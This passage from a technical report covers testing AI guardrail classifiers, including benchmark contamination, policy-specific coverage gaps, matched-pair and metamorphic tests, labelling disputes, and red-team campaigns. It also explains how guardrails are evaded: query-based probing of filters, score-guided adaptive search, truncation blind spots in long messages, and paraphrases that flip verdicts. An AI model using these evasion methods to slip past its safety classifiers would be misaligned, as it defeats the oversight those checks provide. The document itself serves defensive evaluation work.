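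Young concedes that the data can't prove contamination. The new prompts also differ from the public ones in other ways. Many present a request as academic research or a corporate security check, while JailbreakBench mostly asks for harmful things outright. Young also wrote them in styles that seemed likely to get past guardrails. Being public isn't enough to make a prompt easy, since error rates on the two public jailbreak collections, averaged over all ten guardrails, were 56.9% and 54.8%, compared with 8.9–27.8% for the JailbreakBench categories.

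The labels are also a problem. The new prompts that a guardrail was supposed to block include a customer's plea for a refund after the return period and a question about which household chemicals one should never mix. Most safety policies would allow both. The labellers agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), but they were applying Young's policy, which may not be the one the guardrail learned.

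Waibl and colleagues' results also make it unlikely that newness alone caused the drop. They tested Qwen3Guard-8B on 1,100 harmful prompts, 680 of which people or a language model had written for the benchmark. It caught 94.9% of the 1,100 and raised no false alarms on 300 harmless prompts. Even if all its misses were among the 680 new prompts, it caught more than 91% of those. The prompts were direct and unambiguous, and the researchers used the guardrail's strict mode, which counts "controversial" prompts as harmful. So Qwen3Guard can handle new prompts when the harm is plain. That doesn't rule out contamination of the public sets, but framing and policy now seem the more probable explanations for most of Young's result.

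Machine-written test prompts can also unfairly favor guardrails related to the model that wrote them. In an early run of *BELLS-O*, a small Mistral model used as a guardrail caught about 97% of harmful prompts, well ahead of the other systems. An altered Mistral model had generated some of those prompts. When the researchers had another model paraphrase the generated prompts, the guardrail's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. They concluded that the guardrail had been detecting traces of the related model's style.

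To separate contamination from framing, a tester could write four versions of each harmful request: a published prompt, a new prompt in the same direct style, and a version of each with a professional framing. With invented miss rates, the result might be:

| | Direct request | Professional framing |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the published wording | 10% | 55% |
| Newly worded | 12% | 58% |

Here the framing accounts for nearly all the misses, and new wording raises the miss rate by only two or three percentage points. If the published requests had contaminated the guardrail's training data, it would miss a much larger share of the new direct requests than of the published ones. About 200 requests per cell would usually be enough to detect a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 20%. Labellers would have to apply the guardrail's own written policy. Each prompt would also need a harmless counterpart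 with the same framing, so that a guardrail couldn't do well by blocking everything that mentions research.

### Uneven coverage and conflicting policies

Kang and colleagues designed their set to find whole subjects that guardrails fail to cover. They collected more than 150 safety policies from eight fields, including social media, finance and law, and extracted over 1,000 rules. Language models with weak safeguards wrote prompts that break each rule. A further instruction then changed each prompt as little as possible to make its purpose harmless, for example by turning it towards prevention. The researchers ran 19 guardrails on the resulting set of more than 100,000 examples. Miss rates for four of them show the range:

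| Guardrail | Social media messages | EU AI Act | Finance | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 18.4% | 20.7% | 14.0% | 10.0% |
| WildGuard | 14.9% | 27.3% | 22.9% | 13.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 45.2% | 96.2% | 39.4% | 24.1% |
| Azure Content Safety | 87.3% | 98.7% | 100.0% | 98.2% |

Azure's filter missed every prompt about financial misconduct, which is unsurprising because none of the four kinds of harm it scores is financial. A bank would still need to know this before relying on the filter.

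Coverage varies within a field too. On prompts based on Instagram's rules, the 19 guardrails had an average F1 of 71.5% for hate speech and 27.3% for identity misrepresentation. Newer versions of a guardrail cover more subjects but don't improve on all of them. F1 for misinformation rose from 4.5% in Llama Guard 1 to 69.2% in Llama Guard 4, but F1 for hate speech fell from 77.7% in version 3 to 73.4% in version 4. A company that checked only the average after upgrading would not notice the lower hate speech score.

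Kang et al. and Young both report that a smaller guardrail can beat a larger one from the same family, and both use Llama Guard 3 as an example. In GuardSet-X, the 1-billion-parameter version has an average F1 of 48.5%, compared with 42.3% for the 8-billion-parameter version. But the published F1 and recall figures imply that, in each field, only about half of the smaller model's blocks were correct. Because the set has roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, this means the model blocked harmless prompts about as often as harmful ones, which is no better than chance. In Young's test, the smaller model caught more than twice as many harmful prompts but wrongly rejected 13 times as many harmless ones. Neither study shows which model is the better classifier, because neither compared them at the same false alarm rate.

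Some apparent errors are disagreements about policy. NVIDIA's documented instructions for one of its Nemotron guardrails list profanity as a category of unsafe content. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis doesn't list it as a violation in the broad safety policy it wrote for testing some other guardrails. One guardrail could correctly block a prompt that is harmless apart from its swearing under NVIDIA's policy, while another could correctly allow it under Artificial Analysis's. A test set with a single label for that prompt would score one of those decisions as an error.

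Lakera Guard's very high false alarm rate may have a similar explanation. Waibl and colleagues label a harmless request as harmless even when it is worded like a jailbreak, because they are measuring harmful intent. A company that wants to block every attempt to manipulate its model, whatever the purpose, might consider many of Lakera Guard's false alarms correct. The French AI safety centre CeSIA, which develops the BELLS benchmarks, acknowledges in its *Metrics Description* that the line between acceptable and questionable content is arbitrary. Before using a published set, a company should relabel at least a sample under its own policy and see how many labels change.

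### Attack types, delay and cost

Wang and colleagues tested 13 guardrail set-ups against nine attack methods. Some of the methods adapt to their target, but three use fixed lists of prompts. The miss rates of four guardrails that read only the user's input show how little success on one type of attack says about another:

| Guardrail | 1,000 hand-written jailbreaks | 315 harmful prompts in Bengali | 600 multi-turn attacks |
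|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 0.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Llama Guard | 56.3% | 95.2% | 96.7% |
| WildGuard | 3.3% | 79.7% | 75.7% |
| GuardReasoner | 0.9% | 34.9% | 74.0% |

Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, would have looked perfect if tested only on the hand-written jailbreaks. The multi-turn attacks spread a harmful request over several messages, each of which can look innocent on its own.

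The researchers also tested versions of these guardrails that read the model's replies. These seem to do much better, but their miss rates measure something different from those of the input versions. GuardReasoner's average over all nine methods, for example, falls from 28.0% to 14.1%. For every output guardrail, the published miss rate is identical to the attack success rate, so it falls when the protected model refuses, while the input version's miss rate is unaffected by refusals.

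Checking the reply as well as the prompt seems to reduce false alarms. Of 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, WildGuard blocked more than 10% when given only the prompt and less than 5% when also given the reply. A version of SelfDefend, which searches the prompt for harmful passages, had the highest false alarm rate on these prompts, at 22.1%. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, caught more attacks than most guardrails but needed the most memory and caused some of the longest delays. Most of the other guardrails added half a second or less.

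Wang and colleagues combined five measures of safety, efficiency and false alarms into one score. Prompt Guard came first even though it missed 59.7% of attacks on average, because it was fast and used almost no memory. Waibl and colleagues keep detection, false alarms, delay and cost separate because the right balance depends on the application.

*BELLS-O* also updates an earlier finding from the same benchmark series. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) found that general-purpose models, simply asked whether a prompt was harmful, did better than commercial guardrails. By 2026, the best specialised guardrails matched the best general models on direct harmful requests. Specialised guardrails were also typically about five times faster, but general models still did better on most of the jailbreak sets. *BELLS-O* has no authors who work for a guardrail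 vendor, and the UK's AI Security Institute gave the project a grant.

NVIDIA had an interest in the results of Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, because it was a partner in the work and several of its Nemotron guardrails were among those tested. Artificial Analysis states that it carried out the analysis independently, and it published the instructions and policies it used so others can repeat the test.

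Artificial Analysis tested the guardrails on 5,083 prompts from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and all 450 in XSTest, for a total of 7,232. ToxicChat consists of real chat prompts, about 7% of them toxic. The test measured only how the guardrails classified prompts, not replies, and weighted the three sets equally when averaging their F1 scores. Guardrails that caught more harmful prompts tended to block more harmless ones too, and Artificial Analysis concluded that no single guardrail was best for every product. It recommends accepting more false alarms in products such as clinical tools, where one miss can be unacceptable, and more misses in consumer chat.

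The set-up may have favoured some guardrails. The Nemotron models ran with instructions NVIDIA had written for them, while Google's ShieldGemma had to apply a guideline written by Artificial Analysis that was broader than its four advertised categories. The Allen Institute for AI made both WildGuard and WildGuardTest, so they probably use similar definitions of harm. To measure speed, Artificial Analysis timed 450 prompts one at a time after 20 warm-up requests. It ran most guardrails on its own servers but had to call OpenAI's moderation service over the internet, so that service's times include network delay and aren't strictly comparable with the others.

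### Suitable uses for a fixed set

A fixed set is most reliable for checking whether an update has made a guardrail worse. The tester runs the same prompts through both versions and looks, category by category, at those where the verdict changed. McNemar's test helps judge whether the changes are more than chance. The set becomes less informative if developers keep adjusting the guardrail until it passes, because they are effectively training on the test. Testers can avoid this by withholding part of the set from the developers.

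Fixed sets can also rank guardrails if the prompts resemble those the application will receive and the guardrails have similar false alarm rates. These sets are good at finding large gaps, such as Azure's in finance or Prompt Guard's in Bengali, but finding where a gap begins and ends requires prompts that vary one feature at a time.

Fixed test sets can't show how well a guardrail will hold up against someone who learns from its verdicts. Kang and colleagues started with prompts that five of the strongest guardrails all blocked, so all five scored the same on the original set. They then altered the prompts using an automated search guided by model feedback. WildGuard missed 19.8% of the altered prompts, and the 5B version of Granite Guardian missed 92.8%.

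## How a classifier's blind spots are mapped

A blind spot is a describable class of disallowed inputs that a guardrail misses at a rate far above its average. A fixed test set may show that one exists, for instance through a high miss rate in Bengali, but not whether the language or something else about those prompts is responsible. To find the cause, testers write prompts that vary systematically, look for clusters of misses, and check their explanation on new prompts.

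### Policy, dimensions and grid

The tester first writes down the policy, because a guardrail has missed a prompt only if the prompt breaks a rule. Suppose the pharmacy from the first example forbids its assistant to help anyone buy prescription medicines without a prescription, sell counterfeits, drug another person or see another customer's records. Developers train most guardrails on a fixed list of harms, and *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for guardrails that apply a policy supplied by the user, notes that this list largely limits what they can enforce. A general-purpose guardrail may therefore have no category for customer records. *SafePyramid* asks a guardrail to name every rule that an exchange violates. A tester can likewise note beside each prompt every rule it breaks, because a guardrail that catches a prompt for breaking one rule may still fail to detect violations of another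 rule the prompt breaks.

The tester next chooses the dimensions along which prompts will vary, usually topic, language, format, length, tone, stated purpose, and position in a conversation (an opening message or one that follows several harmless ones). Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Seven dimensions with three values each make 2,187 combinations, and testing 50 prompts for each would take more than 100,000 prompts. Fewer than twenty combinations can cover every pair of values at least once, but this smaller set can miss a blind spot that depends on three features at once. A common-sense compromise is to test every combination of values for the three dimensions most likely to matter and hold the others constant.

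Some types of test may not work in every language. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), a set of hate speech tests in ten languages, leaves out two types of test that were in its English original because most of the other languages had no direct equivalent for the slurs involved.

### Matched pairs and allowed twins

The tester writes each request once, then produces versions that differ in only one way, such as the same short request in English and in Polish. If the guardrail catches the English version and misses the Polish one, language is the likely reason. If the two prompts were unrelated, the guardrail might have missed the Polish one because it was harder to classify.

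A classifier's verdict shouldn't change with the language, format or length of a request, but sometimes it should change with the stated purpose. For example, a policy may allow a pharmacist to ask about lethal doses but not a customer who mentions a grudge against someone. The policy has to specify the correct verdict for these cases before the test, or the tester will end up deciding it after seeing the classifier's results.

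Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, used matched pairs to audit five commercial services that score text for hate speech. They made 34 pairs of words, each with a term for a marginalised group and one for the corresponding dominant group, and swapped them in otherwise identical sentences. This produced 25,738 sentence pairs from templates and 9,190 from a collection of real posts. "Gay" raised the hate score by 0.24 on average, while the broader "LGBTQ+" raised it by 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, a rise of 0.24 would block a harmless sentence that otherwise scores 0.3.

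Each disallowed prompt also needs an allowed twin, changed only enough to make the request acceptable. For example, a request for a neighbour's prescription records could be paired with a customer's request for their own. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) shows why, though it tested a language model's own refusals rather than a guardrail's verdicts. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of harmful prompts written in an encoded form. It might have detected the harm through the encoding or simply refused anything encoded, and only harmless encoded prompts could show which.

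The harmless prompts need a baseline too. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmless encoded prompts. The encoding has a large effect if the model refuses 10% of the same prompts in plain text, but little effect if it refuses 95%. A complete comparison therefore includes four refusal rates, for disallowed and harmless prompts with and without the change.

### One bad cell in 36

Suppose the pharmacy's tester chooses four topics, three languages and three lengths, which makes 36 cells. For each topic, the tester writes 50 disallowed requests and puts every one into nine versions, so each cell has 50 prompts and the whole grid has 1,800. With invented numbers, the guardrail might miss 108 of them:

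| Prompts counted together | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 36 cells | 108 of 1,800 | 6.0% |
| All requests for another customer's records | 48 of 450 | 10.7% |
| All Polish prompts | 54 of 600 | 9.0% |
| All long prompts | 55 of 600 | 9.2% |
| Long Polish requests for another customer's records | 30 of 50 | 60.0% |
| The other 35 cells | 78 of 1,750 | 4.5% |

The overall miss rate is 6%, but long Polish prompts that request records get through more often than not. Breaking the results down by one dimension at a time doesn't help much in finding this weakness. Polish prompts, long prompts and requests for records each have a somewhat higher miss rate than average, and nearly all of the excess comes from prompts that fall into all three categories. A team that saw only those three rates might conclude that the guardrail was slightly weak in three areas.

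For 30 misses out of 50, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 46% to 72%. That interval is valid only for a cell chosen in advance, but the tester noticed this one because it was the worst of 36. The worst cell usually looks bad partly through luck. If the true miss rate were 6% in every cell, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one had seven or more misses, a rate of 14% or higher. A tester who reported every such cell would have developers trying to fix blind spots that didn't exist.

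Luck can't explain 30 misses out of 50, because even an interval widened to allow for 36 comparisons runs from about 38% to 79%, far above the rate in the other cells. The tester still has to retest the cell, because its prompts may have something in common besides topic, language and length, such as the same translator. The retest needs new prompts, preferably by a different writer, and its result should be reported separately because pooling the two rounds would keep any luck from the first.

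### Grouping the misses and testing an explanation

Before writing new prompts, the tester reads the missed ones and sorts them by what they have in common. Hartmann and colleagues did this with a random 5% of the errors on two of their test sets, which came to 1,086 misses and 928 false alarms. They took their categories from earlier research on how hate speech classifiers fail, then read each sentence alongside an estimate of how much each word contributed to the score. Implicit hate, which avoids slurs and explicit insults, made up 19–28% of the misses, depending on the service. In another 8–15%, the writer referred to the targeted group by an unfamiliar name. Both categories are consistent with the services relying heavily on the names of groups. So are the false alarms, many of which were neutral sentences that mentioned a group.

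Testers should also read the prompts that the guardrail caught. Suppose that in the pharmacy's worst cell, the translator had turned many of the long requests into formal letters with the actual request in the last line. Of the 50 prompts, 32 end this way. The guardrail missed 29 of those 32, but only one of the other 18. A tester who read only the misses would notice the late request, but also everything else typical of the translator's letters, and couldn't tell which mattered. The caught prompts come from the same translator, but most of them don't end with the request, so its position is the more likely cause of the misses.

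This suggests a hypothesis. The guardrail may cut off long messages before classifying them, and Polish text, which usually breaks into more tokens than English, may reach the limit sooner. A useful hypothesis predicts results that the tester hasn't yet seen:

| 100 fresh prompts of each type | Predicted | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Long Polish request for records, request first | Few misses | 5 |
| Long Polish request for records, request last | Many misses | 91 |
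| Long Polish request on the other topics, request last | Many misses | 88 |
| Long English request for records, request last | Few misses | 6 |

All four predictions hold in this invented case, and the third changes the description of the blind spot. The records cell stood out only because its translator wrote long letters, not because of its topic, so the blind spot extends beyond that cell. Adding Polish requests for records to the guardrail's training data would have fixed nothing, but splitting long messages into shorter pieces before classifying them probably would have helped.

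### Functional tests

The grid works well when testers can list the features of a prompt in advance. A related method starts from a list of things a classifier should be able to do. For each ability, testers write what software engineers call a functional test, a small set of cases with one correct verdict.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to hate speech classifiers in *HateCheck*. They chose 29 abilities to test from 59 candidates, which they drew from earlier research and interviews with 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen of the tests cover ways of expressing hate, such as threats, slurs and misspellings. The other eleven use harmless sentences that closely resemble hateful ones, such as a sentence that quotes an insult to condemn it. Most test cases came from templates with a slot for a group's name, so each of seven groups appears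 equally often in them.

The researchers ran the final 3,728 cases through two research classifiers and two commercial ones. Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit, did best, with 76.6% correct overall. Its results on individual tests in December 2020 show how little that figure reveals:

| Type of sentence | Correct verdict | Perspective correct |
|---|---|---|
| Direct threats against a group | Block | 100.0% |
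| Hate expressed with profanity | Block | 100.0% |
| Hate expressed with a slur | Block | 66.0% |
| Harmless profanity | Allow | 98.0% |
| Condemnation that quotes hate | Allow | 15.6% |
| Harmless sentences that negate a hateful one | Allow | 3.8% |

Perspective could tell harmless swearing from hateful swearing, so it wasn't just blocking rude words. But it blocked nearly every sentence that negated a hateful statement, such as one saying that no member of a group deserves to die.

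Functional tests can also narrow down the cause of an error. The two research classifiers were trained on different data. One was correct on 34.9% of the template sentences about women, compared with about 70% for each other group. The other did worst on sentences about disabled people, at 37.1%. Since the classifiers had the same architecture and the sentences differed only in the group named, the training data are the likely explanation.

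Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result on a functional test shows only that the classifier lacks one particular weakness. Their test cases average fewer than nine words, so a classifier could pass all 29 tests and still fail on long documents.

XSTest, the set of harmless prompts already mentioned, applies the same contrast principle to requests made to chat assistants. One prompt asks how not to "bomb" (fail) a school test. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a false alarm rate of 4.00% on XSTest for the guardrail it introduces, which would be ten of the 250 safe prompts. The figure comes from the guardrail's developers.

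### Metamorphic tests

Functional tests require someone to label each case. Metamorphic testing reduces that work by using a relation between inputs. If a change preserves a text's meaning, the classifier's verdict should stay the same, so a tester who knows the right verdict for the original can use it as the label for every such variant. Even when nobody has labelled the original, differing verdicts on the original and a variant reveal an inconsistency.

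In *MTTM*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) used this method to test commercial moderation software from Google, Baidu and Huawei, along with two research classifiers. To find realistic changes, three people read 2,000 messages from online platforms. They judged 1,476 to be toxic, and 121 of those to have been altered deliberately to evade moderation. The researchers used these to derive eleven kinds of change to characters, words or whole sentences, which they applied to abuse, spam and pornography in English and Chinese.

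The tests used only texts that the software had already caught. The error finding rate is the share of changed versions that the same software let through. The highest rate for a single kind of change was 83.9% for Google, 82.5% for Huawei, 52.2% for Baidu and 91.2% for the research classifiers. Rates varied widely by type of change. The one sentence-level change, which added harmless context, got 41.7% of abusive texts past Google's software and none past Huawei's.

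An error finding rate differs from a miss rate because the test leaves out every text that the software missed to begin with. Huawei's software caught only 598 of the 1,515 abusive texts before anyone changed them, a miss rate of 60.5%. A classifier that catches very little can still have a low error finding rate if the few texts it catches are blatant. Testers should report the miss rate on the original texts alongside the error finding rate.

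Wang, Huang and colleagues also retrained a research classifier on 300 of the changed texts that it had missed. Its error finding rates had ranged from 12.0% to 81.4%, and after retraining none exceeded 5.9%, while accuracy on ordinary texts fell only from 91.5% to 91.2%. This is strong evidence that developers can fix known types of miss with few added examples. However, all 300 texts were toxic, so the classifier may have learned to treat the alterations themselves as a sign of toxicity. Detecting this would have required testing on harmless texts with the same alterations, which the ordinary test set did not include.

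### Metamorphic tests of newer guardrails

Researchers have since applied the same principle to guardrails for language models. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, had a language model rephrase replies and then gave the originals and paraphrases to six guardrails. They counted an original as flipped if at least one paraphrase got the opposite verdict:

| Guardrail | Originals judged clearly unsafe | Ambiguous originals | Originals judged clearly safe |
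|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

The first column is the worrying one, because it covers cases where the guardrail rated a reply unsafe with high confidence and then allowed a rewording of it. The exact figures may be imprecise, since round percentages such as 50, 60 and 75 suggest that some groups contained few texts. The flip rate also depends on how many paraphrases each original has. If every paraphrase had an independent 10% chance of flipping the verdict, about 65% of originals with ten paraphrases would count as flipped.

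A guardrail can pass this kind of test by being consistently wrong. If it allows everything, its verdict never flips between paraphrases. Pinneri and Louizos saw something like this when they tried to train the guardrails to score all paraphrases alike. Training towards the average score of each set of paraphrases produced few flips, but pushed scores towards "safe" and reduced accuracy on a separate benchmark. A more cautious training target cut Llama Guard 3 8B's average flip rate from 44.5% to 24.7% and raised its accuracy from 72.5% to 74.5%. On styles that weren't in the training data, such as legal jargon, flips from unsafe to safe became rarer for all six guardrails, but flips from safe to unsafe became more common for three.

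The added material can also be a document that the application retrieves. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) describes a test of five guardrails on harmful queries, with and without retrieved text. Because every query was harmful, any change from "unsafe" to "safe" was an error. The researchers had no correct labels for replies, so they labelled 150 of the changed verdicts by hand to find out which verdict was wrong. Wording unrelated to harm can also affect the result. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that phrases resembling a refusal can change a guardrail's verdict on a harmful reply.

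### How scores help to choose a fix

A list of misses shows where a guardrail fails, but its scores can help developers decide what to do. Take a threshold of 0.5. A disallowed prompt that scores 0.45 is a near miss, and lowering the threshold slightly would catch it. One that scores 0.02 is a confident miss, and a threshold low enough to catch it would block a great many innocent prompts. The allowed twins show how much room there is:

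| Scores of missed prompts | Scores of allowed twins | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35–0.49 | Below 0.15 | Lower the threshold |
| 0.35–0.49 | 0.30–0.48 | Retrain, since no threshold separates the two groups |
| Below 0.10 | Below 0.10 | Check that the guardrail received the whole text; if it did, retrain |

The pharmacy's long Polish letters would fall in the last row. The guardrail never processed the request, so it scored each letter about as low as its harmless counterpart.

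Hartmann and colleagues found examples of both threshold and training problems. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written set of implicit hate speech, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful texts and raised false alarms on only 1.2% of the others. Its AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was 82.9%, so much of the problem was the threshold. Google's separate Natural Language service had an AUROC of 52.2% on HateXplain, a set of short explicit posts, which is barely better than chance. It missed only 4% of the hateful posts there because it blocked most posts, including 76.8% of the harmless ones. Changing the threshold would only have exchanged one kind of error for the other.

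Lowering a threshold to close one gap also affects every other class of prompt. Perspective already had a false alarm rate of 42.3% on HateXplain, and lowering the threshold to suit ToxiGen would have raised it. Some applications can avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each language or category, if they can reliably tell which one applies.

A score's distance from the threshold is only a rough guide to how robust the verdict is. Ordinary rewording can flip even confident verdicts, as the first column of Pinneri and Louizos's results shows, so a prompt that scores 0.95 is not necessarily safely caught. The scores may also be poorly calibrated, and attacks can make them even less reliable.

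Rescaling a classifier's scores doesn't remove a blind spot by itself. Pinneri and Louizos tried temperature scaling, a standard correction that stretches or squeezes scores around 0.5 to better match the true frequency of harm. The correction never moves a score across 0.5, so with the threshold there, every text keeps its old verdict. For ShieldGemma models, flips among ambiguous texts still dropped from 50% to 3%, which the researchers describe as an improvement in consistency, but the rate fell because the correction changed which texts counted as ambiguous.

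Retraining can correct some wrong verdicts while introducing others. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports an experiment on a language model's own refusals, in which researchers added harmless prompts that closely resembled harmful ones to the model's training data. On new pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, wrongful refusals fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, but correct refusals also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%. Developers who retrain a guardrail to fix one cell should therefore rerun the whole grid, including both prompts in each pair.

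### Whether a changed prompt is still disallowed

Matched pairs and metamorphic tests rely on the tester knowing how a change affects the meaning. Dropping the last three words from "sell me sleeping pills without a prescription" leaves an ordinary request to a pharmacy. A guardrail that blocks the original and allows the shortened version is working correctly, but a test that assumes both mean the same thing would record a miss. Wang, Huang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 44% of the test cases generated by leading methods for language software were false alarms, with altered meaning or broken grammar.

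*Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) describes an automatic filter. A second model estimates the probability that the original text x entails the changed text x′, and the probability that x′ entails x. The filter uses the smaller of the two:

score = min(P(x entails x′), P(x′ entails x))

The filter needs to check entailment in both directions. Asking for sleeping pills without a prescription entails asking for sleeping pills, so a check in that direction alone would accept the shortened sentence. The reverse entailment fails, so a filter that checks both directions would reject the pair.

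Automatic judges also make mistakes. Pinneri and Louizos used a small language model to check that each paraphrase kept its meaning. On a standard set of sentence pairs rated by people, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close enough in meaning by the researchers' standard. That share rose to about 92% when they kept only the model's most confident answers, but the model then found fewer than 7% of the true matches. The rate for their own paraphrases was probably better than 64%, because the model that wrote them was told to preserve the meaning. Still, one published example treats "Prevent any unauthorized access" as a paraphrase of "Don't let anyone in", although only the second would keep out people with permission. Llama Guard's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90 between the two, and at least part of that rise may reflect the difference in meaning.

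Human review is slower than automatic filtering but more reliable. Wang, Huang and colleagues had two annotators rate 1,100 changed texts from 1 to 5 for whether they were still toxic, without showing them the originals alongside, and the average rating was 4.51. A tester with a large grid could use an automatic filter to remove the obviously invalid prompts, then have someone check every miss and a random sample of the catches. Checking only the misses would make the measured miss rate too low, because invalid prompts among the catches would stay in the total.

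### Who decides the label

Even an unchanged prompt can have a disputed label. Röttger and colleagues reduced the problem by leaving out subjects on which their interviewees disagreed, such as humour. Five trained annotators then labelled each of 3,901 draft cases, and at least four agreed with the intended label on 99.4% of them. The researchers dropped the other 22 cases and all others built from the same templates. The remaining cases have very reliable labels, but *HateCheck* can't show how a classifier handles arguable cases, which may be a large part of what a real application receives.

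In Hartmann and colleagues' audit, the researchers who reread the misses thought that 7–12% of them weren't hate speech, depending on the service, and were unsure about another 12–18%. So up to three in ten of the apparent misses may not have been mistakes. The researchers also disagreed with each other fairly often (kappa was 0.59 for misses).

Wrong labels distort the measured miss rate most in the grid cells where a guardrail performs best. Suppose that 3 of 100 prompts labelled as disallowed are harmless, and that the guardrail allows them while missing 2% of the rest. The tester will record about five misses, three of which are labelling errors. In a cell with a true miss rate of 60%, the same three errors would hardly matter. Low miss rates are therefore less trustworthy than high ones unless someone has checked the labels.

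Ideally, two people label each prompt against the written rules before the test, without seeing the guardrail's verdicts, and a third settles disagreements. If a prompt isn't in the policy's language, at least one of the two labellers should be a native speaker of the prompt's language. The policy's owners should have the final decision on labels, since they will have to deal with the consequences of the guardrail's verdicts. If labellers keep disagreeing about one kind of prompt, the rule is probably unclear, and the company has to rewrite it before the guardrail's results on that kind of prompt are meaningful.

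### What outsiders can learn from verdicts

Outsiders can also map a guardrail's blind spots. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied how much an outsider could learn about a spam filter by sending it messages and seeing which ones it blocked. The outsider starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it allows, and wants the version of a spam message that gets through with the fewest changes. They asked how fast the number of queries needed grows with the number of features, such as words, that the filter considers.

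Many spam filters of the time were linear, meaning that they gave each feature a weight and blocked a message if the total exceeded a threshold T:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > T

A feature x₁ might be 1 if the message contains a certain word and 0 if it doesn't. Lowd and Meek proved that when the features are continuous quantities, an outsider can get as close as desired to the smallest change that gets a message past the classifier, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially. Words are harder because they are either present or absent. Even determining whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But a polynomial number of queries is enough to find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

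An outsider can find a gap without understanding the whole filter, and one gap is enough for an attacker. Mapping the blind spots is harder because a tester has to find as many gaps as possible.

Some classifiers are harder to probe. Lowd and Meek describe one that allows exactly two messages and blocks everything else. Someone who knows one of the two can find the other only by luck or by trying an exponential number of possibilities. Such a filter would be unusable, though, because it would block almost all legitimate mail.

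Lowd and Meek tested the theory on two kinds of spam filter trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. When the simulated attacker could change 1,000 common words, it needed a median of about 25,000 queries for one filter and 10,000 for the other. With 23,000 words, the medians rose to 261,000 and 119,000. These figures exclude the 16.3% and 27.6% of attempts that failed at the start. The algorithm was designed for easy analysis, and Lowd and Meek expected that someone with knowledge of spam could succeed with far fewer queries.

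All of this used only verdicts. If the linear filters had also returned their total scores, an outsider could have learned each word's weight by changing the word and seeing how the total moved, which takes about 1,000 queries for 1,000 words. By that rough comparison, hiding the score multiplied the number of queries needed by 10 to 25. That makes hiding it worthwhile, but it wouldn't stop a determined attacker.

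The theorems don't apply directly to modern guardrails, which are neural networks and don't simply add up word weights. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the results to a wider family of classifiers, but that family doesn't include neural networks in general. Scores are probably still more informative than verdicts, because only a score shows whether a failed attempt came closer to succeeding.

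A company has good reason to show scores and harm categories to its own testers but not to ordinary users, and to limit how many queries each account can send. The limit has to be fairly strict to matter, because at one query per second, the rate Perspective allowed in 2024, an account can send 25,000 queries in about seven hours.

Restricting access also hinders independent auditors, who need the same information. Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries and used the returned scores to distinguish threshold problems from deeper ones. Hiding scores from everyone would have made most of that audit impossible. A vendor could instead give scores and a higher query limit to auditors whose identity and purpose it has checked.

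## Red-team campaigns and observation of deployed classifiers

A fixed test set can reveal only the weaknesses that its prompts test. In a red-team campaign, a company invites people, often for money, to try to break its safeguards, and the participants adjust each attempt based on the last one. Most campaigns test the whole application, but they also help with isolated testing. They show which attacks missed by a guardrail a determined person can turn into harm, and the saved attempts provide unusually hard test data.

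### Why adaptive testers need fewer attempts

Suppose a guardrail misses messages that have three features at once, and each feature appears in one of every 20 prompts a tester writes. If the features are unrelated, one prompt in 8,000 has all three (20 × 20 × 20). A fixed set of 1,000 prompts then has an 88% chance of containing no such prompt.

If the guardrail's score drops a little whenever one of the features is present, a person who can see the score can vary the prompt until it drops, keep that feature and look for the next. Each search takes about 20 attempts on average, so finding all three features takes about 60 instead of 8,000. Someone who sees only verdicts gets no such signal until the third feature is in place, but can still get hints from the replies. A reply that stops halfway suggests that an output guardrail cut it off, and a refusal in unusual wording suggests that the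 prompt reached the model.

In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, reported that adaptive attackers had beaten twelve published defences of various kinds. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

### Anthropic's campaigns of 2024 and 2025

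*Constitutional Classifiers*, the January 2025 paper on Anthropic's first pair of classifiers, describes a two-month campaign against a prototype. Sharma, Tong and colleagues recruited participants through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 per report. The researchers were mainly looking for universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on nearly every question in a field, because a non-expert attempting a long scientific process would need many reliable answers.

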